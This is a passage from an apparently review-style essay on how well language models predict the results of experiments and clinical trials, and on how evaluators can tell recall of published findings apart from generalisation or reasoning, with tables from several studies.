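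*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* contains a larger version of this test. Its main task was to reanalyse data from published studies, and the researchers also checked whether Claude Opus 4.7 could already recall the results. They gave it the reference and main claim of each of 180 papers, without the data, and asked whether it recognised the paper. If it answered yes, they asked for the finding, the direction of the effect, the test statistic, the sample size and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. They instructed it not to guess.

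The model reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 standard deviations of the published one. The researchers also read the model's reasoning during the reanalyses and found no sign that it was copying results.

These results make it unlikely that Opus 4.7 could recall effect sizes from the papers, but they are much less informative about whether it could recall roughly what the papers found. The researchers calculated each effect size from a recalled test statistic and sample size, so an error in either would make the effect size wrong. A model that recalled only that an effect was positive and significant would fail this test but do well on directional accuracy. The prompt asked for the direction, but the published summary of the test covers only whether the model was familiar with the paper and how close the effect sizes were.

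It is also a little odd that none of the 14 answers came within 0.20 SD of the published effect. If a plausible guess had a one in three chance of coming that close, all 14 would miss only about once in 300 tries. Perhaps few of the answers contained usable numbers, in which case the test of effect sizes is based on very little data.

The researchers caution that a study in a model's training data may help the model even if it cannot recall the study's effect size. In a reanalysis, for example, the model may interpret the variables better. In a forecast, it may rate one outcome as more plausible than another, with no sign that the study is the reason.

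A forecast that is too close to the published number is another sign of recall, since nobody can predict that number's chance error from general knowledge. Suppose a study and an exact repetition each have a standard error of 3 points. A forecaster whose own errors are typically 4 points will be about 5 points from either result. A model that reproduces the published number will match the original exactly but be about 4.2 points from the repetition. Being closer to the original than to the repetition would reveal recall even if the model answered "no" when asked whether it knew the study.

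GPT-4o's forecast for the Swedish vaccination trial fits this pattern, since it matched the published estimate (4.2 percentage points) and not the effect among the participants reserved for testing (4.7). One match could easily be a coincidence, but the same comparison would be informative across many studies that other teams have repeated, provided that the evaluator allowed for exaggeration by the model. Journals favour large estimates, so a model that overestimates effects would tend to be closer to the original result than to the repetition even if it recalled neither.

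### Models that recognise cancer trials

Fezzi's study of whether late-stage cancer trials would run to completion has the most thorough recall tests. Her recognition rates can't be applied to the 70-experiment archive, because the task was to predict completion rather than treatment effects, and there is much more online about a registered drug trial than about a typical survey experiment. Her methods are still usable there, and they show how a sensible-looking recall test can go wrong.

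She gave four models the design of each of 675 trials, including the disease, the treatments and the criteria for admitting patients, but not the title, registry number or patient numbers. She asked each model whether it recognised the trial and, if so, to give its registry number and outcome. The AUCs in the table come from forecasts made without patient numbers. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

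| Model | Correct registry number | Same, for results posted from 2025 on | AUC on trials it could name | AUC on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 58% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 36% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 39% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Nobody can work out an eight-digit registry number from a trial's design, so a correct number is strong evidence that the model has the trial in memory. It is better evidence than the names of a study's authors, which Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess for their archive, because a model could get the names right just by knowing who works on a topic. A model could also fail to name the authors and still connect a message in the questionnaire with its published result. It could do the same after failing to give a registry number, so the percentages in the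 table are minimums.

The models' own claims to recognise a study are not a reliable measure of what was in their training data. They claimed to recognise between 89% and 99% of the trials, far more than they could name. In the test of effect sizes, where the prompt warned against guessing, Opus 4.7 had claimed to know only 8% of the papers.

A model can recognise a trial without remembering how it ended. When the models gave a definite outcome from memory, they were right in 72% to 87% of cases, while always answering "completed" would have been right for 75% of the trials. The recalled outcomes were informative, ranking the trials with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.82, but the models may have inferred some of them from the design and presented them as memories. The models also remembered too many failures. Of the trials that Opus 5.5 remembered as stopped, 30% had run to completion, compared with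 53% for DeepSeek.

Opus 5.5's forecasts were better for trials it recognized, but DeepSeek's were not. Opus's gap of 0.07 does not necessarily come from recall, because the trials it can name are probably better known, and better-known trials may be easier to predict for other reasons.

Fezzi then gave the models only the registry number and title and invited them to use what they remembered. Each model's AUC was within 0.016 of its AUC on the full design without patient numbers, so the rest of the design added almost nothing. Either recall or general knowledge about drugs would explain this, since a trial's title usually mentions the drug and the disease. Given only the drug and the disease, without the title, the models still reached an AUC of 0.73 to 0.87.

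### Why a late posting date doesn't rule out recall

A common way to check whether a model is recalling trial results is to group the trials by when their results appeared in the registry. If the model recalls outcomes, it should do worse on the latest group. Fezzi used three groups: results posted by 2022, in 2023–24, and from 2025 on.

The latest trials might be harder to predict, so the check needs a control that can't recall published results. Fezzi used a gradient-boosted tree, a statistical model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. She trained it only on earlier trials, using features such as the number of patients and the type of sponsor. If the tree's predictions worsen as much as the language models' do from the oldest group of trials to the newest, the decline would seem to come from harder trials and not from the language models' inability to recall the newest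 results.

The tree declined more than any language model, with its AUC falling from 0.79 in the oldest group to 0.55 in the newest. The AUC of Opus 5.5 without patient numbers fell only from 0.92 to 0.89. Taken at face value, this means the language models were not recalling published results.

Fezzi shows that comparing older and newer trials doesn't rule out recall. A team usually posts its results about a year after the trial ends, and the outcome may be public during that year through news reports, conference talks or the registry's status field. All 675 trials had reached their main completion date by 16 December 2025, before Opus 5.5's cutoff in June 2026, and all but one had reached it before GPT-5.5's cutoff on 1 December 2025. The "newest" trials were therefore not new to the models, which could name them nearly as often as the older ones. A model that recalled outcomes equally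 well in all three groups would show the same flat line as Opus.

The tree was also a bad control, because its accuracy fell for a reason unrelated to how hard the trials were to predict from their design. It relied mainly on the number of patients, which for a stopped trial is the number who had enrolled before it stopped. In the oldest group, the median was 63 patients for stopped trials and 311 for completed ones, so a low number was a strong sign that a trial had stopped. Stopped trials in the newest group had run for longer, and their median was 358, compared with about 229 for completed trials. A low number was no longer a sign of a stopped trial, and the tree lost most of its accuracy.

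The comparison still doesn't work with the patient numbers removed, because the tree's AUC over all 675 trials is then only 0.56, so close to chance that it could hardly fall further. A useful control has to predict fairly well from legitimate information, and a simple statistical model may be unable to do that.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Testing models on outcomes from after their training cutoff avoids this problem. Fezzi did this with 136 trials whose status became final in December 2025 or later, giving four models each trial's last record before the change. Opus 5.5 scored 0.72, GPT-5.5 0.65, Gemini 0.59 and DeepSeek 0.57. The models' advantage over guessing was 44% to 73% smaller than on the 675 older trials.

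If the new trials were as predictable as the old ones, that loss would be the contribution of recall, at least for models with early cutoffs. But unlike the old trials, the new ones were still open in the registry in late 2025, and Fezzi had not required them to have posted results. For 27 of them, the main completion date was before 2024 and the registry status was out of date, so part of the outcome may have been public earlier.

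Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same results avoids the problem of different trials. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, which covers survey answers rather than treatment effects, describes two such comparisons. One tests whether error is lower for models with later cutoffs, using four models with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025. The other compares models by the same developer from before and after the survey results were published, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

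Newer models tend to be better in general, so a later model that predicts more accurately isn't necessarily recalling anything. A lack of improvement is easier to interpret, because if a newer model with access to the results is no more accurate than an older one without it, recall probably contributes little. The researchers had only four models, so they treated the first comparison as a consistency check rather than a formal test.

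Fezzi separated recall from general ability by adding a second set of trials that neither model could have seen. If recall explains part of Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-5.5, the lead should be smaller on those trials.

| Trials whose status became final | Which model could have seen the outcome | AUC, Opus 5.5 | AUC, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to June 2026 (93 trials) | Opus 5.5 only | 0.68 | 0.67 |
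| From July 2026 (43 trials) | neither | 0.82 | 0.59 |

Opus's lead was 0.01 where it could have seen the outcomes and 0.24 where it couldn't, the opposite of what recall would produce. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.45 to −0.04) narrowly excludes zero. Two similar comparisons with Gemini pointed the same way, but both intervals included zero.

Recall can't make a model worse at predicting outcomes it has seen, so part of the 0.24 gap must be luck or a difference between the trials. All three comparisons depend on the same 43 recent trials, of which only nine had stopped, mostly for business reasons or lack of patients. The test is decent evidence that recall does not explain why Opus 5.5 beats GPT-5.5. It is weaker evidence about how much either model recalls, because a model may have learned very little about the last few months before its cutoff.

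### Results that did not exist yet

A model cannot recall a result if it makes its forecast before the data exist, so the evaluator doesn't need to check the model's training cutoff or whether somebody mentioned the result in a talk. However, the evaluator has to wait for the experiment or pay for it.

Manning and Horton (2026) ran such a test in *General Social Agents* with games, in which players' choices affect each other's payoffs. They built simulated players from human choices in a few "seed" games, then had them play a large population of new games that share some ideas with the seeds but have a different structure.

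The researchers preregistered the experiments with real people. On a random sample of 1,500 of the new games, the simulated players predicted people's first choices better than three alternatives: game-theoretic equilibria, a standard model in which players differ in how many steps ahead they think, and the same kind of simulated player without the human data.

A newly invented game has no published result to recall, so this is strong evidence that simulations can predict behaviour without recall. But the accuracy depended partly on human data from the seed games, and the test covered choices within a game, not the effect of a treatment. In a smaller set of separate games, Manning and Horton found that the simulations predicted new participants' choices better than the most relevant published human data did, so even perfect recall of those data would have produced less accurate predictions.

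A similar test used personality questionnaires. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*, GPT-4 predicted the pattern of answers months before anyone had seen the questions. It had made up some of the personality traits from the manual for a Bosch oven, so it is unlikely to have been recalling a published study. This test, too, concerns how people answer questions, and a model can predict answers well while getting treatment effects wrong.

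For treatment effects, the closest equivalent is the study by Lippert and colleagues. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with 24 effects from a large experiment, unpublished at the time, on reactions to men and women who express anger at work. GPT-4 could not have read this experiment, but all 24 effects came from one project on a topic that psychologists had studied before, so it may have known the results of similar experiments. Models also could not have recalled the results of the unpublished laboratory experiments in Tu and colleagues' study or the 33 comparisons of unpublished AI methods in Wen and colleagues' study. Their predictions were better than chance on average in both studies, though the margin for the AI methods was small enough to be luck.

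### Older training text and instructions to forget

Researchers can also exclude recall by controlling a model's training data. Luo and colleagues trained small models from scratch using only papers from before 2023, the year of the BrainBench abstracts. The best of these models scored 72%, and it can't have been recalling a result unless an earlier paper had already reported the same experiment. That score is easier to interpret than the 81% average of the 15 open-weight models in the main test, because the researchers knew the exact training data for only some of those models.

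The 9-point difference between these scores doesn't measure recall, because the models trained from scratch were small and their training text was all neuroscience, so they would probably have scored lower anyway. The main drawback of training on older text is that a model as capable as those of late 2026 needs an enormous amount of text and computation, and few research groups could afford to train one with an early cutoff just to test its forecasts.

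Instructing an existing model to ignore any results it knows, or to answer as if the date were earlier, is hard to trust, though it would be much easier. The models in Fezzi's study could not reliably identify which trials they recognised, and a model can hardly ignore information if it can't identify the source. An abstract in the training data may make a model slightly more likely to predict one outcome, even if the model shows no sign of remembering the abstract.

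An evaluator could test the instruction by giving the same model old and new experiments, with and without it. If the instruction suppresses recall and does nothing else, accuracy should fall on the old experiments and stay the same on the new ones. If accuracy falls on both, the instruction has also made the model worse at forecasting. If it falls on neither, the test can't show whether the model wasn't recalling anything or the instruction didn't work.

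An evaluator could measure the contribution of recall directly by further training two copies of one model. The evaluator would randomly split a set of experiments that neither copy had seen, then train one copy on the published reports of the first half and the other copy on those of the second. Both copies would then predict the results of every experiment. Each experiment would have one prediction from a copy trained on its report and one from a copy that wasn't, so differences in difficulty, in the spread of the effects and in the copies' general ability would cancel out.

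## If recall is not the whole answer, what else are they using?

Language models have predicted experimental results that nobody had published, so recall can't be their only source. Suppose a model predicts, without any report of the experiment in its training data, that the promise of school meals will raise support for the sugary-drinks tax. It may have learned from similar published experiments, in which people liked a tax better once they knew what it paid for. It may have used common knowledge, such as that most people want children to eat well. It may have taken a cue from the wording, because researchers who add a sentence to a message usually hope it will persuade. Or it may have inferred the result from details of the case, such as how small the tax is and how many respondents have children.

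All four sources lead to the same prediction here. To find out which one a model uses, researchers need to test it on experiments where the sources lead to different predictions, or remove one source and see whether accuracy falls.

| Source | Should succeed | Should fail | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar published findings | in well-studied fields | where studies are few or misleading | train a model without the related papers |
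| Common knowledge | on everyday reactions, studied or not | on unfamiliar groups and materials, and on results that defy common sense | train a model without any research papers |
| Cues in the wording | when the text reveals what the researchers hoped for and they were right | on neutral descriptions and failed hypotheses | change the wording and keep the meaning |
| Particulars of the case | when a stated detail changes the usual result | when the description omits that detail | change one decisive detail and keep the rest |

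An easier way to test whether a model relies on similar findings is to compare it with a program that looks up the most similar past experiments and copies their results. Wang and colleagues' program ranked AI experiments much less accurately than Claude Opus 5 did, so Opus was doing more than copying the closest case in those records. But Opus was trained on far more studies than the records contained, so it may still have relied on similar findings from elsewhere.

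*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) discusses a model that uses only common knowledge to forecast an A/B test, in which a company randomly shows users one of two versions of a product. The forecast is unlikely to be right unless the model's general knowledge of users covers both how they normally behave and how they respond to the change. Further training on the company's usage data would improve the model's knowledge of normal behaviour, but it would teach the model little about responses to changes unless the data included such responses.

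Common knowledge can also support opposite predictions. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, the experiment that models most often failed was about how waiting time affects purchases, and it was difficult even for the strongest models. One possible reason is that a long wait puts customers off but can also suggest that the product is worth waiting for. Predicting which effect is stronger would then require the details of the experiment.

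Researchers call it an interaction when a detail changes the usual result. For example, the promise of school meals might persuade parents but not other people. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) compared results from simulated participants with 133 published findings on media effects. The simulations reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). We would expect this gap if models made little use of details. But repeat studies with people also reproduce fewer interactions than main effects, partly because interactions need larger samples. And with only 22 cases, the true rate for interactions could be anywhere from about 13% to 48%.

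### BrainBench without the methods

Luo and colleagues tested whether the models' success on BrainBench came from the result sentences alone. They reran the test with only the sentences that contained an altered result, leaving out the background and methods, and accuracy fell sharply. If the false versions had simply sounded odd, the models should have done about as well without the rest of the abstract.

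In another version, the researchers mixed sentences from different abstracts in the same subfield. The text around a result was still about, say, the molecular biology of neurons, but it no longer described the experiment that produced the result. The models did better than with no context but worse than with the intact abstract. The general topic therefore helped, and details of the particular study helped further.

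It is less clear which information about the study mattered. The researchers removed the background and methods together, and the background often contains the question or hypothesis, which hints at the expected result. Mixed abstracts are also incoherent and unlike anything in the training data, which alone may have lowered accuracy. A better comparison would keep the methods and remove any sentence that hints at the expected result.

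The researchers also tracked the models' preference through the text. The two versions of an abstract are identical up to the first altered word, so a preference at that word can depend only on what comes before it. On more than half of the abstracts, a model preferred the true version both there and at the end, so those choices can't have come merely from detecting a clash between an altered result and a later sentence. On other abstracts, the preference changed along the way, so the later text also had some influence.

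A model can apparently score fairly well without common knowledge from outside neuroscience. Luo and colleagues trained models only on neuroscience papers, and the largest, with 774 million weights, scored 72%. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights and was trained on general text, scored 70.5%. Both scored below the main group of models, which averaged 81%, so the comparison doesn't show what the larger models used.

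### Learning from text printed backwards

A person predicting a result starts with the methods and asks what would follow from them. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, tested models that could not work in that order. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, from scratch on 20 years of neuroscience papers, in three sizes from 124 million to 774 million weights. They then trained a second set of models on the same papers with every character in reverse order. These models also took BrainBench in reverse, so they read each abstract's conclusion before its methods.

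The backward models scored slightly higher than the forward ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. At the largest size, both beat the human experts. This is less strange than it looks, because the probability of a text can be calculated in either direction:

p(text) = Π p(token i | all earlier tokens) = Π p(token i | all later tokens).

A perfect model would give every abstract the same probability whether it read the text forward or backward, so it would make the same choices on BrainBench either way. Surprisingly, small, imperfect models also did about equally well in both directions. The backward models had higher perplexity, which suggests that reversed text was somewhat harder to learn, but the forward and backward models divided text into different tokens, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable.

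A model can therefore do well on BrainBench by recognizing which methods, results and conclusions belong together, without deriving the result from the methods. This ability also differs from human reading, because nobody could learn neuroscience by reading papers backwards. The difficulty of abstracts for the models correlated only weakly with their difficulty for experts, at 0.13 for the forward models and 0.05 for the backward ones.

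The equal scores are not very precise. With 200 abstracts, each score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and comparing only three model sizes makes a difference hard to detect. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards. A current model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may well work out the result from the methods, but a high score on BrainBench is not evidence that it does.

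### When one word changes the meaning

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models' moral ratings follow wording or meaning. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's. Schröder and colleagues changed a few words, or even a single letter, in 30 of these scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. People and several models then rated both versions. The table gives average ratings for four scenarios, with negative numbers for immoral acts.

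| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Closing a lift before an elderly "neighbour" can get in → "mosquito" | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| "Breaking" a wounded combatant's hand → "taking" it | −2.3 → −1.2 | −3.9 → −2.6 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.2 → −1.3 | −3.8 → −2.4 |

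If the two sentences about the beard were the conditions of a survey experiment, the treatment effect would be 3.4 points among people and 0.1 in the simulation. Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to similar strings of words, but not necessarily to similar meanings. They found discrepancies even in Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments.

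But GPT-4o-mini did take some account of meaning. In the last two rows, its ratings changed slightly more than people's. The changed sentences in those rows describe ordinary acts, whereas people rarely write about keeping a mosquito out of a lift. The model may also have treated "shave" as a misprint for "shame", as a careless human reader might. The failures are therefore good evidence that this small model from 2024 relied too much on familiar text when a scenario was unusual. They are weaker evidence about the most capable models of late 2026, which would need the same test.

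Li and Ji found similarly mixed results when they edited climate messages. Reversing a message changed the predicted attitudes somewhat, but milder edits sometimes did too.

Irrelevant text can also mislead models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam and found that adding an irrelevant passage to a question lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points. Models that reason by default scored higher overall, but they lost about as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode. Answering exam questions differs from forecasting results, but descriptions of experiments are full of details that don't affect the result, so the same weakness could matter there.

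### Background facts chosen by experts

For each SciPredict question, experts had listed background facts, mostly from earlier studies that the paper cited. Sehwag and colleagues tested models with these facts, with no facts, and with facts the models had written themselves.

The experts' facts raised every model's accuracy, by 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points. The average gain was about 3 points, or 12 of the 405 questions. Models were usually less accurate with their own facts than with no facts, and adding their own facts to the experts' rarely helped.

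For most models, the experts' facts helped partly by reminding them of things they already knew. The researchers turned each fact into a question, and every model could already answer more than 70% of the questions. When the researchers removed the facts a model already knew, most models predicted less accurately than they had with the full list. Their difficulty was evidently in picking out the relevant facts from everything they had learned, which is a large part of inferring a result from the particulars of a case.

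Some of the gain may also come from how the facts were chosen, because the experts who chose them had read the paper and knew the result. Suppose the school-meals experiment found no effect and an expert listed "many voters distrust promises about how taxes will be spent". That fact is true and was available before the experiment, but choosing it hints at the result. A cleaner test would have experts choose the facts after reading only the description.

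General reasoning ability may be part of what the models use, but the evidence is weak. Across the 15 models, accuracy on SciPredict had a correlation of about 0.46 with accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. That accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in SciPredict accuracy. With only 15 models, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. DeepSeek v3 predicted comparatively well despite a very low score on the exam.

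### Does reasoning step by step help?

Luo and colleagues suspected that step-by-step reasoning would not help models on BrainBench. They thought it should help if predicting a neuroscience result is like making a deduction, but not if the prediction depends on many weak, interrelated signals from across the field.

Later studies of other tasks have found that reasoning provides between no benefit and a moderate one. More reasoning effort helped only slightly in Wang and colleagues' AI experiments, and it did not help GPT-6 Astra rank Tu and colleagues' laboratory experiments.

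Bansal and colleagues found a clearer gain when they varied the reasoning level of models predicting how changes to machine-learning programs would affect a score. The analysis covers 269 of the 288 changes because some runs failed or lacked a usable prediction. The table shows their R² values converted to correlations.

| Model | Lowest reasoning level | Highest reasoning level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
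| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.53 | 0.62 |

This improvement is worthwhile for someone choosing one change to run. If effects and predictions are roughly normally distributed, the change that Opus 5.5 ranks highest at the highest level would on average deliver 70% of the best change's gain over the average change, compared with 59% at the lowest level. The improvement between levels was clearly above zero for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Opus. Two weaker models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, showed little difference between levels.

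The same three models also predicted less accurately when they received only the idea, without the code edits. Opus improved further when it also received a description of the data and the first 20 rows. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, but Opus's gain from the idea alone to the full prompt clearly exceeded it. That gain is the best evidence here that a strong model uses the details of a case.

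Reasoning may help more with code than with people because a model can trace what an edit does to a program, whereas a respondent's reaction depends on many small influences. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from the same series on tasks that require working out what other people believe or want. The reasoning models did better on one set of tasks, worse in every pairing on another, and worse in most pairings on a third. These tasks involve the kind of inference that predicting a survey experiment would need, though they are not forecasts of experiments either.

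Any comparison of a model's accuracy with and without reasoning depends on how the reasoning is prevented. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 29 open-weight models still answered at length about a third of the time when told to show no working, and that much of the extra text was reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers began the answer for the model and stopped it after at most 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen4-Max by 2.7 points compared with asking for a short answer, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing one.

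The gains Bansal and colleagues measured may also understate the benefit of reasoning, since they compared maximum reasoning with low reasoning rather than with none. But the full benefit isn't necessarily several times larger. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points. Forcing a short answer also excludes only written reasoning, since the model still does a great deal of computation before its first word. To measure the gain for forecasts, an evaluator would have to force short answers on the forecasts themselves.

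### Surprising results

Surprising results are useful because three of the four sources (earlier studies, common sense and the researchers' hopes) often point to the expected answer. When all three are wrong about an experiment, only the details of that experiment could point to the right result.

Suppose 90 of 100 effects go in the direction that most people would expect. One model correctly predicts the direction of 85 of those and none of the 10 surprising effects. Another correctly predicts 79 expected effects and 6 surprising ones. Both have a directional accuracy of 85%, but only the second could help a research team foresee that its idea will backfire. The evaluator has to record what people expect before anyone sees the results, because almost any result can seem predictable afterwards.

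Evidence on null results suggests that many models resemble the first model. GPT-4 predicted an effect in most cases where Cui, Li and Zhou's original studies had found none. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned system is a partial counterexample from AI research. It was about as accurate when the older of two methods performed better as when the newer one did, though a newer method's failure isn't always a surprise.

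*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that models inherit the scientific literature's preference for positive results, since failed experiments often go unpublished. It proposes testing this by giving models the starting information for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. A biased model would be expected to give high probabilities of success to trials that failed.

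High forecasts for trials that failed would not by themselves show bias. If 60% of the trials succeeded, an unbiased forecaster that couldn't tell them apart would give every trial a 60% chance of success, including the failures. An average forecast well above the actual success rate, such as 80% when 60% succeeded, would be evidence of bias. The trials would also have to be new to the models, since Fezzi's study found that models can identify many completed trials from their design.

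### Memorised literature or reasoning?

People often ask whether a model is reasoning or has merely memorised the literature. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two by placing generalisation to new problems at the core of reasoning. By this standard, every successful prediction of an unpublished experiment involves reasoning, but so does predicting a new patient's blood pressure with a regression line fitted to earlier patients' data, which few people would call reasoning.

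Models may most often predict results by applying patterns they learned from many similar studies. For example, a model that has read hundreds of studies of messages about taxes can learn that naming a popular purpose for a tax usually raises support for it. The model can then apply this pattern to a new message without recalling any single result or reasoning from a theory of how voters think.

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) mentions a more precise definition of memorisation as the effect that omitting specific training data would have on a prediction. The same idea could separate all three cases if we trained a model on three versions of its text and asked about the same experiment each time.

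| Training text | Recall | Generalising from similar studies | Deriving the result from a mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | right | right | right |
| Without reports of this experiment | wrong | right | right |
| Also without all similar studies | wrong | wrong | right |

Tests on unpublished experiments belong in the middle row, where generalising and deriving give the same answer. Kolluri and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on past experiments improved predictions for entirely new studies also belongs there. Testing the last row would require training a capable model on text that omits a whole line of research but still explains the mechanism, such as how a drug binds to its target. Deciding what counts as similar would be difficult.

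Human experts generalise in this way too. Luo and colleagues compare the models to scientists who develop intuitions from years of papers, conferences and data. A neuroscientist who finds one abstract more believable than another has seldom derived the result from the physics of neurons, but we wouldn't say they were only recalling the literature.

The best evidence that some predictions involve reasoning comes from examples where the details overturned the usual answer. For example, Opus 5 correctly predicted that a variant of the Muon training technique would do harm, although similar changes had helped elsewhere. In Tu and colleagues' fluorescence task, accuracy depended largely on whether the model chose the right mechanism. The gains from more reasoning effort and from seeing the code also fit the view that the models are reasoning, at least for the strongest models.

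Models often handle evidence in ways a competent reasoner wouldn't, which counts against the idea that they reason their way to predictions. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026) had models judge whether scientific hypotheses were feasible, with different amounts of information about relevant experiments. They sometimes did worse with half of the evidence than with the hypothesis alone, whereas someone who combined evidence sensibly should lose accuracy gradually as information is withheld. When the evidence was mismatched, models rarely questioned whether it tested the hypothesis. In SciPredict, a language model acting as judge found logical or reasoning flaws in an average of 87% of the wrong answers. That figure is harder to interpret without knowing how often correct answers contained the same flaws.

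Bickley warns that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people. The warning is reasonable for the survey experiments, where GPT-4's accuracy could come largely from common knowledge and from generalising over many similar studies. Whether we call this reasoning matters little when a new message resembles dozens of earlier ones, but it matters a good deal when an experiment has few precedents, because a model that can only generalise from similar studies then has few to draw on.

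## What do model predictions add to human forecasts and human data?

A team planning an experiment seldom has to rely on a model alone, because it can also ask people to forecast the result or run the experiment on a small sample first. Combining a model's predictions with either of these can improve accuracy, even if the model is no more accurate by itself, if it makes different mistakes.

### Averaging people and models

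Hewitt and colleagues had 2,659 members of the public forecast effects from the 70-experiment archive. In the 2024 version of the study, their pooled forecasts correlated at 0.79 with the observed effects, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4's forecasts. Bickley reports that in the 2026 version, combining the human and model forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. The two sets of forecasts must therefore have contained partly separate information about the results.

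The gain from averaging depends on how similar the two sets of forecasts are. If they vary equally, correlate with the results at r₁ and r₂, and correlate with each other at r₁₂, then their average has a correlation with the results of

r_avg = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2·r₁₂).

The table applies this to correlations of 0.85 and 0.79.

| Correlation between the two sets of forecasts | Correlation of their average with the results |
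|---|---|
| 0.67 (unrelated errors) | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 |

A simple average of GPT-4's predictions and human forecasts is more accurate than GPT-4 alone only if the two sets have a correlation below 0.86. In megastudies, GPT-4 scored 0.37 and experts scored 0.25 on the same effects. Averaging their predictions would raise the score to 0.42 if their errors were unrelated.

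People and models both tend to overestimate effects, and averaging their predictions doesn't remove an error they share. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) to forecast a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory tasks. The median forecast for the benefit of having a language model was 27%, and the actual figure was 5%. The superforecasters were more accurate than either group of experts.

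### One experiment and 119 experts

In 2024, Lippert and colleagues made an early comparison of models and experts, using the experiment on men's and women's anger at work. The experiment had 7,665 participants in 23 countries, and independent teams created 27 versions of it, including videos, audio recordings and a graphic novel. Each participant saw someone react to an incident with or without anger, then rated that person on six characteristics, such as competence, warmth and dominance. The 24 effects are the differences in ratings between the two conditions, calculated separately for each characteristic, gender of the person shown and gender of the participant.

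The researchers put all 24 questions in one prompt, gave it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 50 times each, and averaged the valid answers. The table also includes the unaided forecasts of two groups, mostly students, recruited at the University of Auckland.

| Forecasters | Average individual r | Pooled r | Pooled squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
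| GPT-3.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Auckland, group 1 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Auckland, group 2 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

Pooling helped the students most. Individually they forecast poorly, but their pooled forecasts correlated with the results about as well as the researchers' did. The students were much worse than the researchers at predicting the size of the effects, with a typical error of about 0.4 SD compared with 0.14 SD (the square roots of the values in the last column). GPT-4 was close to the researchers on both correlation and error.

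These correlations are less impressive than they look. The researchers expected people to judge angry women more harshly than angry men, but this bias did not reliably appear. Because gender made so little difference, the effects varied mostly between the six characteristics. A forecaster could score well just by knowing, for example, that anger makes people seem more dominant but less warm. Lippert and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.95 for GPT-4's correlation, treating the 24 effects as independent. If only six were effectively independent, the interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.99.

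### Forecasting with a chatbot's help

The two Auckland groups then had 25 minutes to revise their forecasts. One group (116 people) could consult a GPT-4 chatbot, and the other (107 people) could search the web but not use chatbots. The median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot and from 0.30 to 0.28 with web search. Only the chatbot group's drop was statistically significant, but the two drops did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.11), so the experiment doesn't establish that the chatbot helped more than web search.

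Participants gained much less from the chatbot than they could have. When the researchers asked GPT-4 all 24 questions, its median squared error was 0.09. A participant who copied the chatbot's answers to every question could have expected an error about two thirds lower than the group's initial median, but the actual median fell by only 15%. Some participants may have asked the chatbot about anger in general, or trusted their own judgment more than its figures.

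If everyone consults the same model, their forecasts may also become more alike, which would make pooling less useful. *AI-augmented predictions* tested this on general forecasting questions and found no consistent evidence of it. When the researchers left out one unusual question, people with an assistant designed to forecast well improved their accuracy by 41%, and people with a "noisy" assistant improved theirs by 29%. In Auckland, the chatbot group's pooled correlation stayed at 0.92 after the revisions, while its pooled squared error fell from 0.13 to 0.08. The chatbot evidently improved the group's estimates of how large the effects were, but not its ranking of them.

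### Correcting predictions with a human sample

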